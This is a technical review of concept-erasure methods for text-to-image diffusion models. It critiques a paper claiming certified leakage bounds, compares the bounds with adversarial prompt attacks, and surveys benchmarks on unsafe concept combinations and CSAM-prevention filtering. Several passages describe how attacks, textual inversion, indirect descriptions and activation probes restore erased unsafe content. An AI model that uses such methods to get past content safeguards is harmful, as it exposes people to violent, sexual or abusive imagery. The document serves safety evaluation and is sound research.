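The bound also counts false alarms twice. When the pixel classifier flags a harmless image, both the share of flagged images and the error rate rise, although a false alarm can't hide a leak. The formula that Lee and colleagues recommend subtracts the expected false alarms instead. If the pixel classifier mislabeled 13.7% of violent images and 13.7% of harmless ones, the formula would estimate the true rate of violence at 2.9%. The two error rates probably differ, but the estimate shows how uncertain the 15.8% figure is.

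An unedited generator also produced surprisingly few flagged images from prompts chosen for their harmful content. The borderline embeddings may be one reason. If so, a user who types the original prompts could get violent images more often than in the audit.

### Six erasures and thirty-six comparisons

The main experiment covers 23 concepts on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo: ten artistic styles, ten celebrities, and three categories of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence). Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, the erasure methods are CA, which trains the generator to treat a concept like a broader one; SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the concept; and CoGFD, which erases combinations of concepts.

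For each concept, Mansi and colleagues used 2,400 prompts to train the probe and the two classifiers, and reserved 600 for the certificate. They took the unsafe prompts from an existing collection, keeping those a moderation model scored as most harmful. For styles and celebrities, they started with templates such as "An image of" followed by a name, and had a language model rephrase them.

They compared the bounds with three attacks, each of which produced up to 500 adversarial prompts per concept. P4D ran only on SD-Turbo, because its code can't handle SDXL-Turbo's two text encoders. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of the strongest attack and the second is the certified bound, both in percent and averaged over the concepts in the group:

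| Method | SD-Turbo: styles | SD-Turbo: unsafe | SD-Turbo: celebrities | SDXL-Turbo: styles | SDXL-Turbo: unsafe | SDXL-Turbo: celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 38.4 / 39.5 | 27.9 / 28.9 | 6.9 / 10.5 | 23.1 / 29.9 | 15.7 / 16.8 | 16.7 / 31.9 |
| ESD | 60.0 / 63.7 | 19.4 / 20.8 | 40.0 / 55.2 | 11.4 / 28.2 | 20.1 / 54.6 | 10.8 / 54.2 |
| MACE | **50.2 / 42.7** | **25.0 / 21.9** | 15.0 / 53.6 | 10.8 / 50.1 | **36.9 / 32.5** | 11.2 / 21.3 |
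| SSD | 38.3 / 54.6 | 46.7 / 71.1 | 13.3 / 65.2 | 43.9 / 46.6 | 42.7 / 69.9 | 25.2 / 54.2 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 5.1 | 48.3 / 49.2 | 3.4 / 5.3 | 20.4 / 25.9 | 30.8 / 30.9 | 31.2 / 50.8 |
| CoGFD | 5.4 / 8.2 | 18.9 / 19.5 | 8.6 / 9.5 | **15.3 / 15.1** | 46.6 / 48.0 | 25.5 / 31.7 |

The bound is higher than every attack's success rate in 32 of the 36 cases. On average, it exceeds the strongest attack's success rate by about 11 points. The abstract gives a margin of 16.2%, which is close to the average over all attacks, including the weak ones.

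Three of the four exceptions (in bold) involve MACE, on SD-Turbo's styles and on unsafe content in both generators. The fourth is CoGFD on SDXL-Turbo's styles, where the difference is only 0.2 points. When MACE erases unsafe content from SD-Turbo, all three attacks beat the bound.

Mansi and colleagues attribute these cases to incoherent adversarial prompts that a single steering direction can miss, and propose also training the probe on such prompts. They note that the averages for unsafe content cover only three categories, so one category can shift them.

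A simpler explanation than incoherent prompts is that an attack's success rate and the bound describe different inputs. The success rate is measured over prompts that an attacker selected, while the bound limits an average over the auditor's steered embeddings, so either can be larger without contradicting the theorem. Incoherent prompts can't be the whole explanation, because many of the paper's own examples target celebrities, where the bound stayed above the attacks in all 12 cases.

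### An average along one line

The defined quantity is an average, so the 73.7% in the worked example can't apply to all adversarial prompting in the concept subspace, although the paper describes it that way. An attacker might still find a steering distance that produces violence every time.

A guarantee for most inputs is a useful middle ground between an average and a guarantee for every input. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose training classifiers to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. An average bound already supports a similar claim, because it limits how many steered embeddings can leak often.

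The operator could also get a true worst-case bound along a single line by smoothing the generator with Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in the probe's direction. Each test of 10,000 clean images would then certify a 1% limit over a stretch $1.74\sigma$ long, so six tests would cover $10\sigma$ around one prompt.

Steering along a single direction works poorly for broad concepts. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that two existing methods for erasing violence suppressed bloodshed but left gunfights and riots. They argue that no single direction can represent such a concept, so they use a set of prototypes, which they obtain by grouping the differences between images with and without the concept.

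Even a narrow concept may need more than one direction. In a small experiment in *SuMa* (2025), textual inversion restored a concept after erasure with CA, one of the six methods that Mansi and colleagues certify. The embedding it found had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 with the erased word, while the erasure seemed to cover words with a similarity above 0.6. Moving along one line could easily miss such an embedding.

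The samples are also clustered, with about 230 steered embeddings and 20 images per prompt in the main experiment, so the certificate holds only for the test prompts and their variants. If each prompt counted as one draw, the four margins in the SDXL-Turbo example would total about 26 points instead of 4, and the bound would rise from 73.7% to about 96%.

Erasure can also work less well on prompts that only imply the concept. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, includes long prompts that describe an unsafe concept without naming it. With unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, classifiers found the concept in 52.9% of images when the prompt named it and 39.4% when the prompt only described it. After erasure with MACE, the rates were 18.6% and 34.5%, so the descriptions now produced the concept more often than the explicit prompts did. A leakage bound based on the most explicit prompts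 could therefore be too low for indirect ones.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar images

The second step of the proof needs the pixel classifier's error rate on images from the erased generator. The paper's lemma requires only independently drawn images and doesn't specify which generator makes them. If the error rate was measured on images from the original generator, the bound could be too low.

In a small test, *EMMA* compared the labels of three classifiers with human labels. People listed the objects in 50 images per concept and method, for four erased objects. The best-suited classifier's labels overlapped with the human labels by 97% on images from unedited Stable Diffusion, but by 65% to 70% on images from MACE, UCE and ESD. For a classifier based on CLIP, the overlap fell from 97% to about 50%.

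This error rate counts every object in the picture, not only the erased one, so it is not the rate the theorem needs. Some of the images from the erased generators also came from indirect prompts, while none from the original did, which may explain part of the drop. The certificate's pixel classifier could lose less accuracy because Mansi and colleagues trained it for a single concept. But if its error rate were 20 points higher on images from erased generators, the certified bound would have to rise by 20 points.

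*TILDE* (2026) also reports that conventional classifiers often mislabelled generated images, and instead uses a vision-language model, which was much more accurate in manual checks. Checking any judge's accuracy on one concept may reveal little about its accuracy on another. In Fiedler's tests, a judge from the Gemma family was about equally reliable on two models' answers to mathematics questions, but its reliability differed greatly between the two models on biology questions.

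### Why a high bound does not show leakage

A gap between an upper bound and the attack success rates doesn't show that the attacks missed any risk, although Mansi and colleagues interpret it that way. An upper bound of 100% is correct for every generator and exceeds every attack's success rate, but it isn't evidence of leakage. For SSD on SD-Turbo's celebrities, the strongest attack succeeded 13.3% of the time and the bound was 65.2%, but the true leakage could be anywhere below 65.2%.

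Showing hidden leakage would require a lower bound, which an auditor can get from the same measurements by subtracting the errors and margins instead of adding them. For unedited SDXL-Turbo, this gives 15.8% minus 13.7% minus 3 points, which is below zero, so the audit can't prove that even the unedited generator produces violence.

With accurate labels, it is easy to get a lower bound on the leakage rate when leaks are not too rare. If people find the concept in 30 of 1,000 images, the exact binomial method gives a lower bound of about 2.2% at 95% confidence. If they find no leaks, the lower bound is zero.

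Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues avoid this problem for text in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). A language model assigns a probability to each next word piece, so they can calculate the exact probability of any answer. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search misses most of them.

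This doesn't carry over directly to images, because the starting noise is continuous and any single latent has probability zero. An auditor would have to find a region of noise that leads to the concept and measure its probability. For many purposes, it would be enough to take one successful adversarial prompt, generate images from it with many random seeds, and calculate an ordinary lower bound for that prompt.

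The published totals contain some indirect evidence of leakage. ESD and MACE change the denoising network but not the text encoder, so the text part of the bound should be identical for the same concepts. On SDXL-Turbo's celebrities, ESD's bound is 32.9 points higher than MACE's, and the difference must come from the images. If the pixel classifier is equally accurate on both, it flagged at least 32.9% of ESD's images. Subtracting the paper's average pixel error for SDXL-Turbo, 3.7%, and the two margins leaves about 26%. The strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time.

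ESD may therefore leak more on these celebrities than the attacks suggest, as Mansi and colleagues believe. But this conclusion depends on the share of flagged images, which the results table doesn't show separately, and not on the size of the upper bound. Results for ordinary prompts without any attack, which the table also lacks, would probably have shown the same thing without a certificate.

### Bounds that look too small

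The theorem's bound can't be lower than its allowance for classifier errors and margins, because the rates of failed steering and flagged images can't be negative. On SD-Turbo, Mansi and colleagues report accuracies of 94.2% for the embedding classifier and 93.1% for the pixel classifier. The errors are therefore 5.8% and 6.9%, and adding the 4 points of margins gives a minimum of about 16.7%. The same calculation for SDXL-Turbo gives 16.4%.

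Six of the 36 published bounds are lower than this. The smallest are 5.1% for styles and 5.3% for celebrities, both for UCE on SD-Turbo. The margins account for 4 points of the 5.1, which leaves an average of 1.1 points across the ten styles for both classifiers' errors, failed steering and flagged images.

The classifiers may be much more accurate for styles and names than for unsafe content, but this could explain the gap only if the published accuracies are not averages over all 23 concepts. If they are, the three unsafe categories would need combined error rates of about 89% on SD-Turbo to bring the average up to 12.7%, which is impossible because some of the bounds for unsafe content are only about 20%. The accuracies might instead come from a smaller comparison of classifiers, in which case they would be of little use for judging any particular bound.

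The worked example allows a second check that doesn't use those accuracies. For violence on SDXL-Turbo, failed steering, the embedding classifier's errors and the margins add up to 44.2%. CA normally leaves the text encoder unchanged, so its bound for violence should be at least that high. Even if CA's bounds for hate and sexual content each consisted only of the 4 points of margins, the average over the three categories would be 17.4%, above the published 16.8%. The difference is small, but apart from the violence errors already counted, the 17.4% assumes perfect classifiers and no flagged images. Including the pixel classifier's 13.7% error on violence raises the minimum to 22%.

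One possible explanation is that the table leaves out some of the classifier errors, and another is that the bounds come from different classifiers. Mansi and colleagues also tried a non-linear type of classifier, with accuracies of 99.9% and 99.2% on SD-Turbo. Its allowance would be 4.9%, just below the smallest published bound. However, they rejected this type as overfitted (too closely adapted to its training data) and state that they used the linear one, so the match may be a coincidence.

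I would not treat the 5.1% as a certified bound until someone explains how it fits the theorem. UCE may still leak 5.1% or less on these styles, since the strongest attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. If the table omits the whole allowance, the bound would rise to roughly 22%, and all 36 bounds would exceed the attack rates. Publishing the four measured rates for each concept and method would settle the question.

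### What remains useful

The paper shows that an auditor can state a leakage limit with a confidence level and account for classifier errors, without waiting for an attack to succeed. If the error rates come from the erased generator's own images, the theorem gives a valid bound on average leakage for the chosen prompts and steering distances. On one graphics processor, the certificate took 25 minutes per concept, compared with 40 for MMA-Diffusion and 114 for P4D. The experiment with larger query budgets is useful on its own because it doesn't depend on the theorem.

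An improved version could follow ordinary sampling practice by using a new prompt for each image, computing the exact binomial bound, and having people label a sample of images from each erased generator. Reporting a lower bound as well as the upper one would show how much of the result is leakage and how much is uncertainty.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply, an independent replication or a revised version. Experimental audits have continued. In November, Shi and colleagues' activation probe brought nudity back in 77% of images after erasure with MACE. For Pikachu, the highest rate among the six erasures they tested was 25%. Some flagged images contained only textures or parts of the concept.

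## What compositional erasure means, and how models combine what they learned apart

Mansi and colleagues certified CoGFD only on single concepts, although its developers built it to remove combinations. Compositional erasure is erasure that must still hold when a prompt combines concepts. Researchers use the term for at least three different tasks:

- Removing a combination while keeping its parts. The generator may draw zebras and may draw top hats, but not a zebra in a top hat.
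- Removing a concept in all its forms, including subtypes and descriptions. After the erasure of "vehicle", neither "a red car" nor "a metal box on four wheels, stuck in traffic" should produce a vehicle.
- Removing several concepts from the same picture. After the erasure of Pikachu and polar bears, a prompt that puts both in a snowy clearing should produce only the clearing.

Let $A$ be the event that an image shows a zebra, and $B$ the event that it shows a top hat. To keep the two apart, an edit must make $\Pr(A \cap B)$ small for every prompt, while $\Pr(A)$ stays high for zebra prompts and $\Pr(B)$ for hat prompts. To remove both, it must make $\Pr(A \cup B)$ small. Destroying the generator's ability to draw zebras helps to remove both, but it fails if the aim is only to keep them apart. Removing a single concept in all its forms also means making the probability of a union, $A_1 \cup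 A_2 \cup \dots$, small, but nobody has a complete list of the concept's subtypes and descriptions.

### Removing a combination and keeping its parts

Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, start from the observation that many combinations can express one theme. A developer who wants no sketches of cats also has to think of pencil drawings of kittens. CoGFD therefore begins by compiling a list:

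1. A language model takes one forbidden combination and writes down others that mean the same or fall under it. It also splits each combination into its parts.
2. A second language model checks these relations and asks for corrections until it finds no more errors.
3. The program picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process for a fixed number of rounds.

Fine-tuning then changes how the generator responds to the listed combinations. It acts on the early denoising steps, which settle the structure and texture of an image, while later steps fill in details. Let $D(p)$ measure how far the edited network's noise estimates for prompt $p$ have moved from the original's:

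$$D(p) = \sum_{\text{early } t} \big\| \Phi_\theta(z_t, p) - \Phi_0(z_t, p) \big\|_2$$

For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the training minimises

$$w\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-w)\, e^{D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)}$$

The first term falls as the response to "a cat in sketch style" moves away from the original. The second rises if the response to "cat" or "sketch style" alone also moves away from its original.

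Nie and colleagues measured the effect on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the CLIP score, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The score fell from 33.1 to 22.4 for the erased combinations, but only from 31.4 to 29.8 for their separate parts. When they applied the same training to the last quarter of the denoising steps instead of the first, the score for the combinations was still 31.0, which supports their choice of the early steps.

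They also erased 100 pairs of an object and a painting style, one pair at a time, and compared CoGFD with five other erasure methods. The next table shows how often a classifier still recognised the object when the prompt combined it with a different style, and the style when the prompt combined it with a different object, in percent:

| Erasure | Same object, new style | Same style, new object |
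|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| CA | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SalUn seems to remove sketched cats largely by damaging the model's ability to draw sketches, and FMN by damaging its ability to draw cats. CoGFD preserves both abilities much better. But the test may exaggerate CoGFD's advantage, because Nie and colleagues continued training with every method until the classifier found neither the object nor the style in images from the forbidden prompt. That is stricter than necessary, since the task allows a photograph of a cat. The other methods might have done less damage if training had stopped earlier.

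Nie and colleagues also tested whether the list covers a whole theme. For each of ten themes, each with 100 combinations, they gave each method one combination and generated 495 images from the other 99. Human judges found far fewer images of the theme after CoGFD than after the other methods. The result still depends on which combinations the language models list, and the training gives no bound on leakage even for those.

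### Fifty-one pairs of safe concepts

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoHamsters, a benchmark covering 51 pairs of concepts that are acceptable separately but together suggest something unsafe, such as hate, violence or illegal activity. The name refers to hamsters being harmless alone but fighting when they share a cage. Language models proposed candidate pairs from the viewpoints of people with different backgrounds, and experts selected the final ones. The benchmark has 20,073 prompts, of which 5,851 ask for a forbidden pair in ordinary language, without adversarial wording.

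Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested 13 generators. They counted a failure only if an image showed both concepts and conveyed the unsafe meaning, as judged by a classifier they had trained for the purpose. Results for four of the generators, in percent:

| Generator | Draws both concepts | Avoids a failure | Avoids a failure when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.59 | 58.54 | 14.67 |
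| SDXL | 76.78 | 28.45 | 6.81 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.43 | 9.45 | 3.09 |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35 | 1.57 | 0.93 |

The oldest generator looks safest mainly because it often fails to draw both things. When it succeeds, the image is unsafe about 85% of the time. Better generators follow the prompt more closely, so they produce the forbidden combination more often.

The way the researchers chose the prompts made a high failure rate for FLUX.1 almost certain. They generated an image from each candidate prompt with FLUX.1 and kept the prompt only if the image matched the requested concepts. Experts then removed prompts whose images did not carry the intended meaning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was not used to select the prompts and still failed on about nine in ten, so its result is better evidence.

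A user can also supply the two concepts as separate pictures and ask for a single scene. Given two harmless pictures, GPT-image-2 drew both concepts in 86% of cases and avoided the unsafe meaning in only 23% of those. A certificate for changes to the prompt would not cover these picture inputs.

Filters had trouble with such images because no single object in them is forbidden. In CLIP's embedding space, the images mostly lay near or between pictures of the separate concepts and did not form a clear cluster of their own. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker caught none of the unsafe images from FLUX.1, and the best image filter, Q16, caught 53%. A prompt filter called NSFW-T caught 83%, and the two together caught 92%. Based on the published precision and recall, this combined filter also flagged about 35% of the harmless samples. Its precision was still 97% because the test set contained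 more than ten unsafe samples for every safe one.

Retraining the detectors on the benchmark helped considerably, but less for pairs they had not seen. The share of unsafe images they caught, in percent:

| Detector | Before retraining | Pairs seen in training | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46 | 90.56 | 68.26 |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74 | 84.87 | 69.89 |

The detectors evidently learned something general about unsafe combinations, since they did much better than before on new pairs. But part of the improvement came from recognising particular pairs, and new pairs keep appearing as memes and cultural associations change.

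Erasure achieved less than the detectors. For the ten pairs with the most prompts, unedited SDXL avoided a failure 22.8% of the time. CoGFD raised this to 37.6%, and KSCU, the best of the nine methods, raised it to 44.6%. CoGFD preserved the individual concepts, which appeared in 95.4% of images, compared with 95.9% before. But the forbidden pairs still appeared together in 70% of images, down from 81%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues used each method's default settings, and most of the methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so careful tuning for SDXL might give better results.

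### Subtypes and descriptions

Erasing "vehicle" from a model can work completely for prompts that use the word "vehicle" but have almost no effect on prompts for cars. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces the SEE benchmark to test for this. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each object has 64 prompts, because size, colour and material can each take one of three values or be absent, which makes 5,056 prompts.

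They erased each category from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, including UCE, ESD and MACE, and then prompted for members of the category, such as "car" or "red car" for "vehicle". For seven of the 11 categories, the generator still produced the erased category in at least 80% of cases, whichever method was used. After the erasure of "vehicle", the rate was between 92% and 95%, compared with 96% for the unedited generator. This is unsurprising for closed-form edits such as UCE, because their formula doesn't require "car" to change when only "vehicle" is on the list of concepts to erase.

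Erasing a longer list of variants can help, but erasing them all at once can still leave the concept in place. When Saha and colleagues used a single edit to erase all 63 variants of "couch" that name a size, colour or material, the generators still drew couches. Erasing the variants one after another worked better.

The attributes of an erased object can also end up on another object. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce blue plants. Across such prompts, the second object took on the first object's attribute in 35% of images before erasure and in 52% to 61% afterwards.

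Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, present a method, HGSS, that looks up subtypes in a dictionary. It leaves the generator's weights alone and edits the prompt embedding before each image:

1. It searches the prompt for the erased word itself.
2. If that fails, it consults WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a dog and a dog is a mammal. A separate rule prevents "baseball bat" from counting as a mammal.
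3. For terms that WordNet does not cover, it falls back on the similarity of CLIP embeddings.
4. It subtracts the direction of the terms it has found from the prompt embedding.
5. During the early denoising steps, it adjusts the embedding further so that the remaining attributes stay with the right objects.

The next table compares HGSS with Semantic Surgery, the method it extends, which relies on embedding similarity alone. The figures are the percentage of cases in which an erased category came back through one of its members:

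| Erased category | Unedited | Six methods tested by Saha and colleagues | Semantic Surgery | HGSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 92.6 | 89.7 to 94.8 | 33.8 | 1.6 |
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 91.6 to 95.4 | 21.1 | 6.3 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 58.9 to 66.1 | 29.0 | 19.0 |
| Indoor | 86.0 | 57.4 to 62.2 | 31.5 | 25.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 91.7 | 81.3 to 84.3 | 29.54 | 10.02 |

The improvement on animals is impressive, but kitchen and indoor objects remain a problem. Many of them have compound names, which HGSS treats cautiously to avoid mistakes like the one with the baseball bat. The method also harms related concepts that it should preserve. They scored only 30 out of 100, about the same as with Semantic Surgery. Dai and colleagues caution that this score is not comparable with the 53 to 67 for the other six methods, because the sets of concepts to preserve differ.

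SEE always names an object, so these results reveal little about prompts that describe an object without naming it. For example, Nie and colleagues note that a generator may still draw Superman from "male", "blue tights" and "red cape" after it has unlearned his name. None of these terms is a subtype of Superman, so a dictionary of subtypes would not connect them to him. The EMMA benchmark had already found that descriptions can get past an erasure more often than the name does.

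### Several concepts in one scene

*MOSAIC* (Ko, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that earlier tests of multi-concept erasure checked each concept in a separate image. Its benchmark puts two or three concepts in the same scene, chosen from ten cartoon characters and ten objects. It has about 28,000 prompts, and for each one FLUX.1 drew every requested concept with three different seeds.

Their method, Mosaic, starts with a small set of extra weights for each concept, trained to erase only that concept. At each of the first 21 denoising steps, it runs the original generator alongside one version for each erased concept. If the version with Mario erased gives a very different result from the original in one region, Mario is probably taking shape there, so Mosaic uses the erased version in that region and the original everywhere else. This takes about two and a half times the usual compute.

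A vision-language model judged whether the target concepts were gone. The success rates, in percent:

| Concepts to remove | Mosaic | MACE | EraseAnything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two characters | 55.2 | 29.2 | 4.0 |
| One character and one object | 34.2 | 20.9 | 2.9 |
| Two objects | 23.7 | 13.5 | 1.3 |
| Three characters | 24.8 | 22.9 | 2.6 |
| Three objects | 7.7 | 8.4 | 0.0 |

Some of these failures come from the single-concept add-ons, which removed Luigi every time but a wolf only 16% of the time. On average, they succeeded on 91% of images with characters and 58% of images with objects. If failures were independent, two characters would both be removed about 82% of the time, well above the 55% that Mosaic achieved. The comparison is rough because Ko and colleagues measured the single-concept rates on only part of the benchmark, but it suggests that concepts are harder to erase when they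 share a scene.

Even the 55% may be too high. The judge is told to answer "present" only if a concept is clearly and unmistakably visible, so a doubtful trace counts as a success. A certificate of absence would have to count it as a failure. Mosaic also doesn't extend naturally to artistic styles, because a style affects the whole picture rather than one region.

### Concept fusion

Generators can combine concepts that never appeared together in their training images, an ability called concept fusion. This makes all three tasks harder. A developer could delete every picture of a zebra in a top hat and keep the rest, and the generator might still be able to draw one.

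In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues studied how this ability develops in small diffusion models. Each picture showed a single circle or triangle, which was red or blue and large or small. The training set covered four of the eight combinations: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The models still learned to draw the other four. They first learned the three that differ from a training example in one respect, such as the large blue triangle, and later learned the small blue triangle, which differs from every training example in at least two.

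The ability to combine concepts appeared quite suddenly, because all the parts have to be right at once. Okawa and colleagues scored an image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct. If each probability is 50%, the product is 12.5%, but it rises to 73% when each is 90% and to 97% when each is 99%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like a jump in the ability to combine them. A generator that fails to combine two concepts today may succeed after a little more training, although concepts that were rare in the training data took considerably longer. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying results from such a simple setting directly to large generators.

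Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with photographs in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a position paper on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The law forbids testing for the material itself, so they used hair colour and eyeglasses as harmless substitutes. They trained generators on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. Each training set had 4,000 people with one hair colour and no eyeglasses, and between 64 and 4,000 people with eyeglasses and a different hair colour.

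With ordinary sampling, blonde people with eyeglasses appeared in about 0.1% of images when the training set had 750 portraits with eyeglasses, and in 1.5% when it had 1,000. In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blonde, the researchers steered the sampler towards one feature in the early steps and the other in the later steps. Both features appeared together in 9% of images when the training set had only 64 portraits with eyeglasses, and in 27% when it had 250.

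Kale and colleagues describe ordinary sampling as a measure of propensity and steering as a measure of capability. An audit that uses only ordinary sampling could therefore certify a low rate for a combination that the generator readily produces under steering. Hair colour also differed between the two experiments, so steering may not explain the whole gap. The claim that no training image showed both features depends on CelebA's labels, and a few mislabelled portraits could have shown both.

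These results also weaken retraining as a standard for absence, since a generator may draw a combination that was missing from its training data.

A developer could go further and filter out one of the two concepts entirely. Cretu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this by filtering out images of children, using a child wearing glasses as the harmless test combination. Current detectors could not find every image of a child in a training set. Even when a small percentage remained, producing a child wearing glasses took only a few more queries than without filtering. Fine-tuning could also restore a concept after perfect filtering. They conclude that current filters offer limited protection for generators with private weights and none for those with public weights, and that filtering also makes it harder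 to generate legitimate pictures of children.

### When separate concepts combine exactly

A theorem by Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, describes a case in which fusion works perfectly. Let $p_b$ be the distribution of background images, such as an empty savannah, and $p_i$ the distribution of images with concept $i$ added. The composition of the concepts is

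$$C(x) = p_b(x) \prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)}$$

Suppose a zebra affects only the lower half of the picture and a hot-air balloon only the upper half, and that the two halves are independent. The proof then has three steps:

1. In the zebra's ratio, the upper half has the same distribution above and below the line, so it cancels. Only the lower half remains. For the balloon, only the upper half remains.
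2. Multiplying the ratios by $p_b$ gives a distribution whose lower half comes from the zebra pictures and whose upper half comes from the balloon pictures. Every sample shows both.
3. Diffusion adds independent noise to every coordinate, so the halves stay independent at every noise level. A sampler that combines the separate noise estimates by the same rule therefore reaches exactly this distribution.

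The formula uses only the background and the separate concepts, so an edit that leaves zebras and balloons intact also preserves everything needed to compose them. Hair and eyeglasses roughly fit the theorem's condition, since they occupy mostly different parts of a portrait, but a cat and a sketch style do not. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so overlapping concepts may combine too. The theorem also concerns a sampler that combines separate estimates, whereas an ordinary generator receives both concepts in one prompt.

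Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what structure an image embedding must have for simple classifiers trained on only some combinations of concepts to recognise the concepts in every combination. For concepts that are either present or absent, they prove that the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, with the directions for different concepts at right angles. The proof assumes a standard training method and that classifiers trained on different suitable sets of combinations agree. In tests, CLIP and similar models partly had this structure.

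The sum has an awkward consequence for erasure. If prompt embeddings had the same structure, then

$$x_{\text{zebra in hat}} = x_{\text{zebra}} + x_{\text{hat}} - x_{\text{neither}}$$

and for any attention matrix $W$,

$$W x_{\text{zebra in hat}} = W x_{\text{zebra}} + W x_{\text{hat}} - W x_{\text{neither}}$$

A closed-form edit that left all three terms on the right unchanged would also leave the combination unchanged. So a closed-form edit could remove the zebra in a hat only by changing the model's response to zebras, to hats, or to prompts with neither.

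The equation can hold only approximately in real generators. The theorem concerns image embeddings, while Stable Diffusion's text encoder mixes each word with its neighbours, so "zebra" has a slightly different embedding when "hat" follows it. An edit could use that difference to single out the combination of zebra and hat. Fine-tuning can also change the non-linear layers of the denoising network, which this argument does not cover.

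## Why certificates do not carry over to combinations

Fine-tuning may be able to stop a model from generating zebras in top hats without affecting its ability to generate zebras or top hats separately, but proving that it has done so is a different problem. Some obstacles only make an audit more expensive. Others leave the auditor without a well-defined thing to count, or without a lawful way to count it.

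### What bounds on the parts imply

Let $A$ again be the event that an image shows a zebra, and $B$ the event that it shows a top hat. At any given prompt, the two separate probabilities limit the probability of seeing both:

$$\max\big(0,\ \Pr(A)+\Pr(B)-1\big) \;\le\; \Pr(A\cap B) \;\le\; \min\big(\Pr(A),\,\Pr(B)\big)$$

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because every image with both a zebra and a hat contains a zebra. The lower bound holds because images that lack at least one of the two make up at most $(1-\Pr(A)) + (1-\Pr(B))$ of the total, and the rest show both.

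The upper bound helps a developer who is willing to give up one of the parts. If zebras appear in at most 0.1% of images for a given prompt, then so do zebras with hats, zebras with bicycles and every other combination that includes a zebra. Certificates also carry over when the aim is to remove both concepts from a scene. The probability that either or both appear is at most $\Pr(A)+\Pr(B)$, so if each concept has a limit of 0.1%, at most 0.2% of images contain any of the two.

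In both cases, the certificates have to cover the prompt that asks for the combination. A bound estimated from sampled prompts about Mario does not apply to a prompt about Mario and Luigi. Experiments by Ko and colleagues also suggest that concepts are harder to erase when they appear in the same scene.

If the developer wants to keep both parts, the bounds are far too wide to be useful. At a prompt where zebras and hats each appear in 60% of images, they may appear together in 20% to 60% of them. If each appears in 50%, the range is zero to 50%. Multiplying the two rates would give the correct figure only if the concepts appeared independently, and the purpose of the edit is to keep them from appearing together.

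The lower bound also limits what the developer can require. If the combination may appear in at most 1% of images at every prompt, the rates at which its two parts appear can add up to at most 101% at any prompt. For example, if 80% of the images generated for "a zebra in a top hat" show a zebra, at most 21% can show a top hat. The requirement to keep the parts must therefore apply to prompts that ask for each part alone.

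An auditor can avoid these bounds by counting images that show the whole combination. Each image either shows both a zebra and a hat or doesn't, so the zero-hit bound applies, and a named combination is no harder to certify by sampling than a single concept. Existing certificates for its parts don't help. Limits also carry over only from smaller combinations to larger ones. A limit on zebras with hats also applies to zebras with hats and bicycles, but a limit on all three together doesn't limit any two of them.

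### Smoothing brings the combination back

To cover prompts that nobody has tested, the auditor needs something like smoothing, which makes nearby prompts behave alike. But "a zebra" and "a top hat" may be close to "a zebra in a top hat", and the generator must still be able to produce each of them on its own.

Combining the smoothness lemma with the lower Fréchet bound shows how serious this is. Both results are standard, but no published paper appears to combine them this way. Suppose a smoothed generator shows a zebra in 99% of images for the prompt "a zebra" and a hat in 99% for "a top hat". Let $d$ be the distance from each prompt's embedding to the embedding of the joint prompt, and $\sigma$ the size of the added noise.

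1. The lemma limits how fast the zebra's rate can fall. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, a zebra still appears at the joint prompt with probability at least $\Phi(2.33 - d/\sigma)$.
2. The same limit applies to the hat.
3. By the lower Fréchet bound, the two appear together with probability

$$\Pr(A\cap B) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi\!\left(2.33-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

If $d$ equals $\sigma$, each concept appears in at least 90.8% of images at the joint prompt, so they appear together in at least 81.5%. If $d$ equals $2\sigma$, they appear together in at least 25.6%. No edit can push the rate below these minimums, because the argument uses only the noise and the two rates that the developer wants to keep. A 1% limit on the combination is possible only if $\sigma$ is below about $d/2.3$.

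A developer who accepts worse results for the permitted prompts can use more noise:

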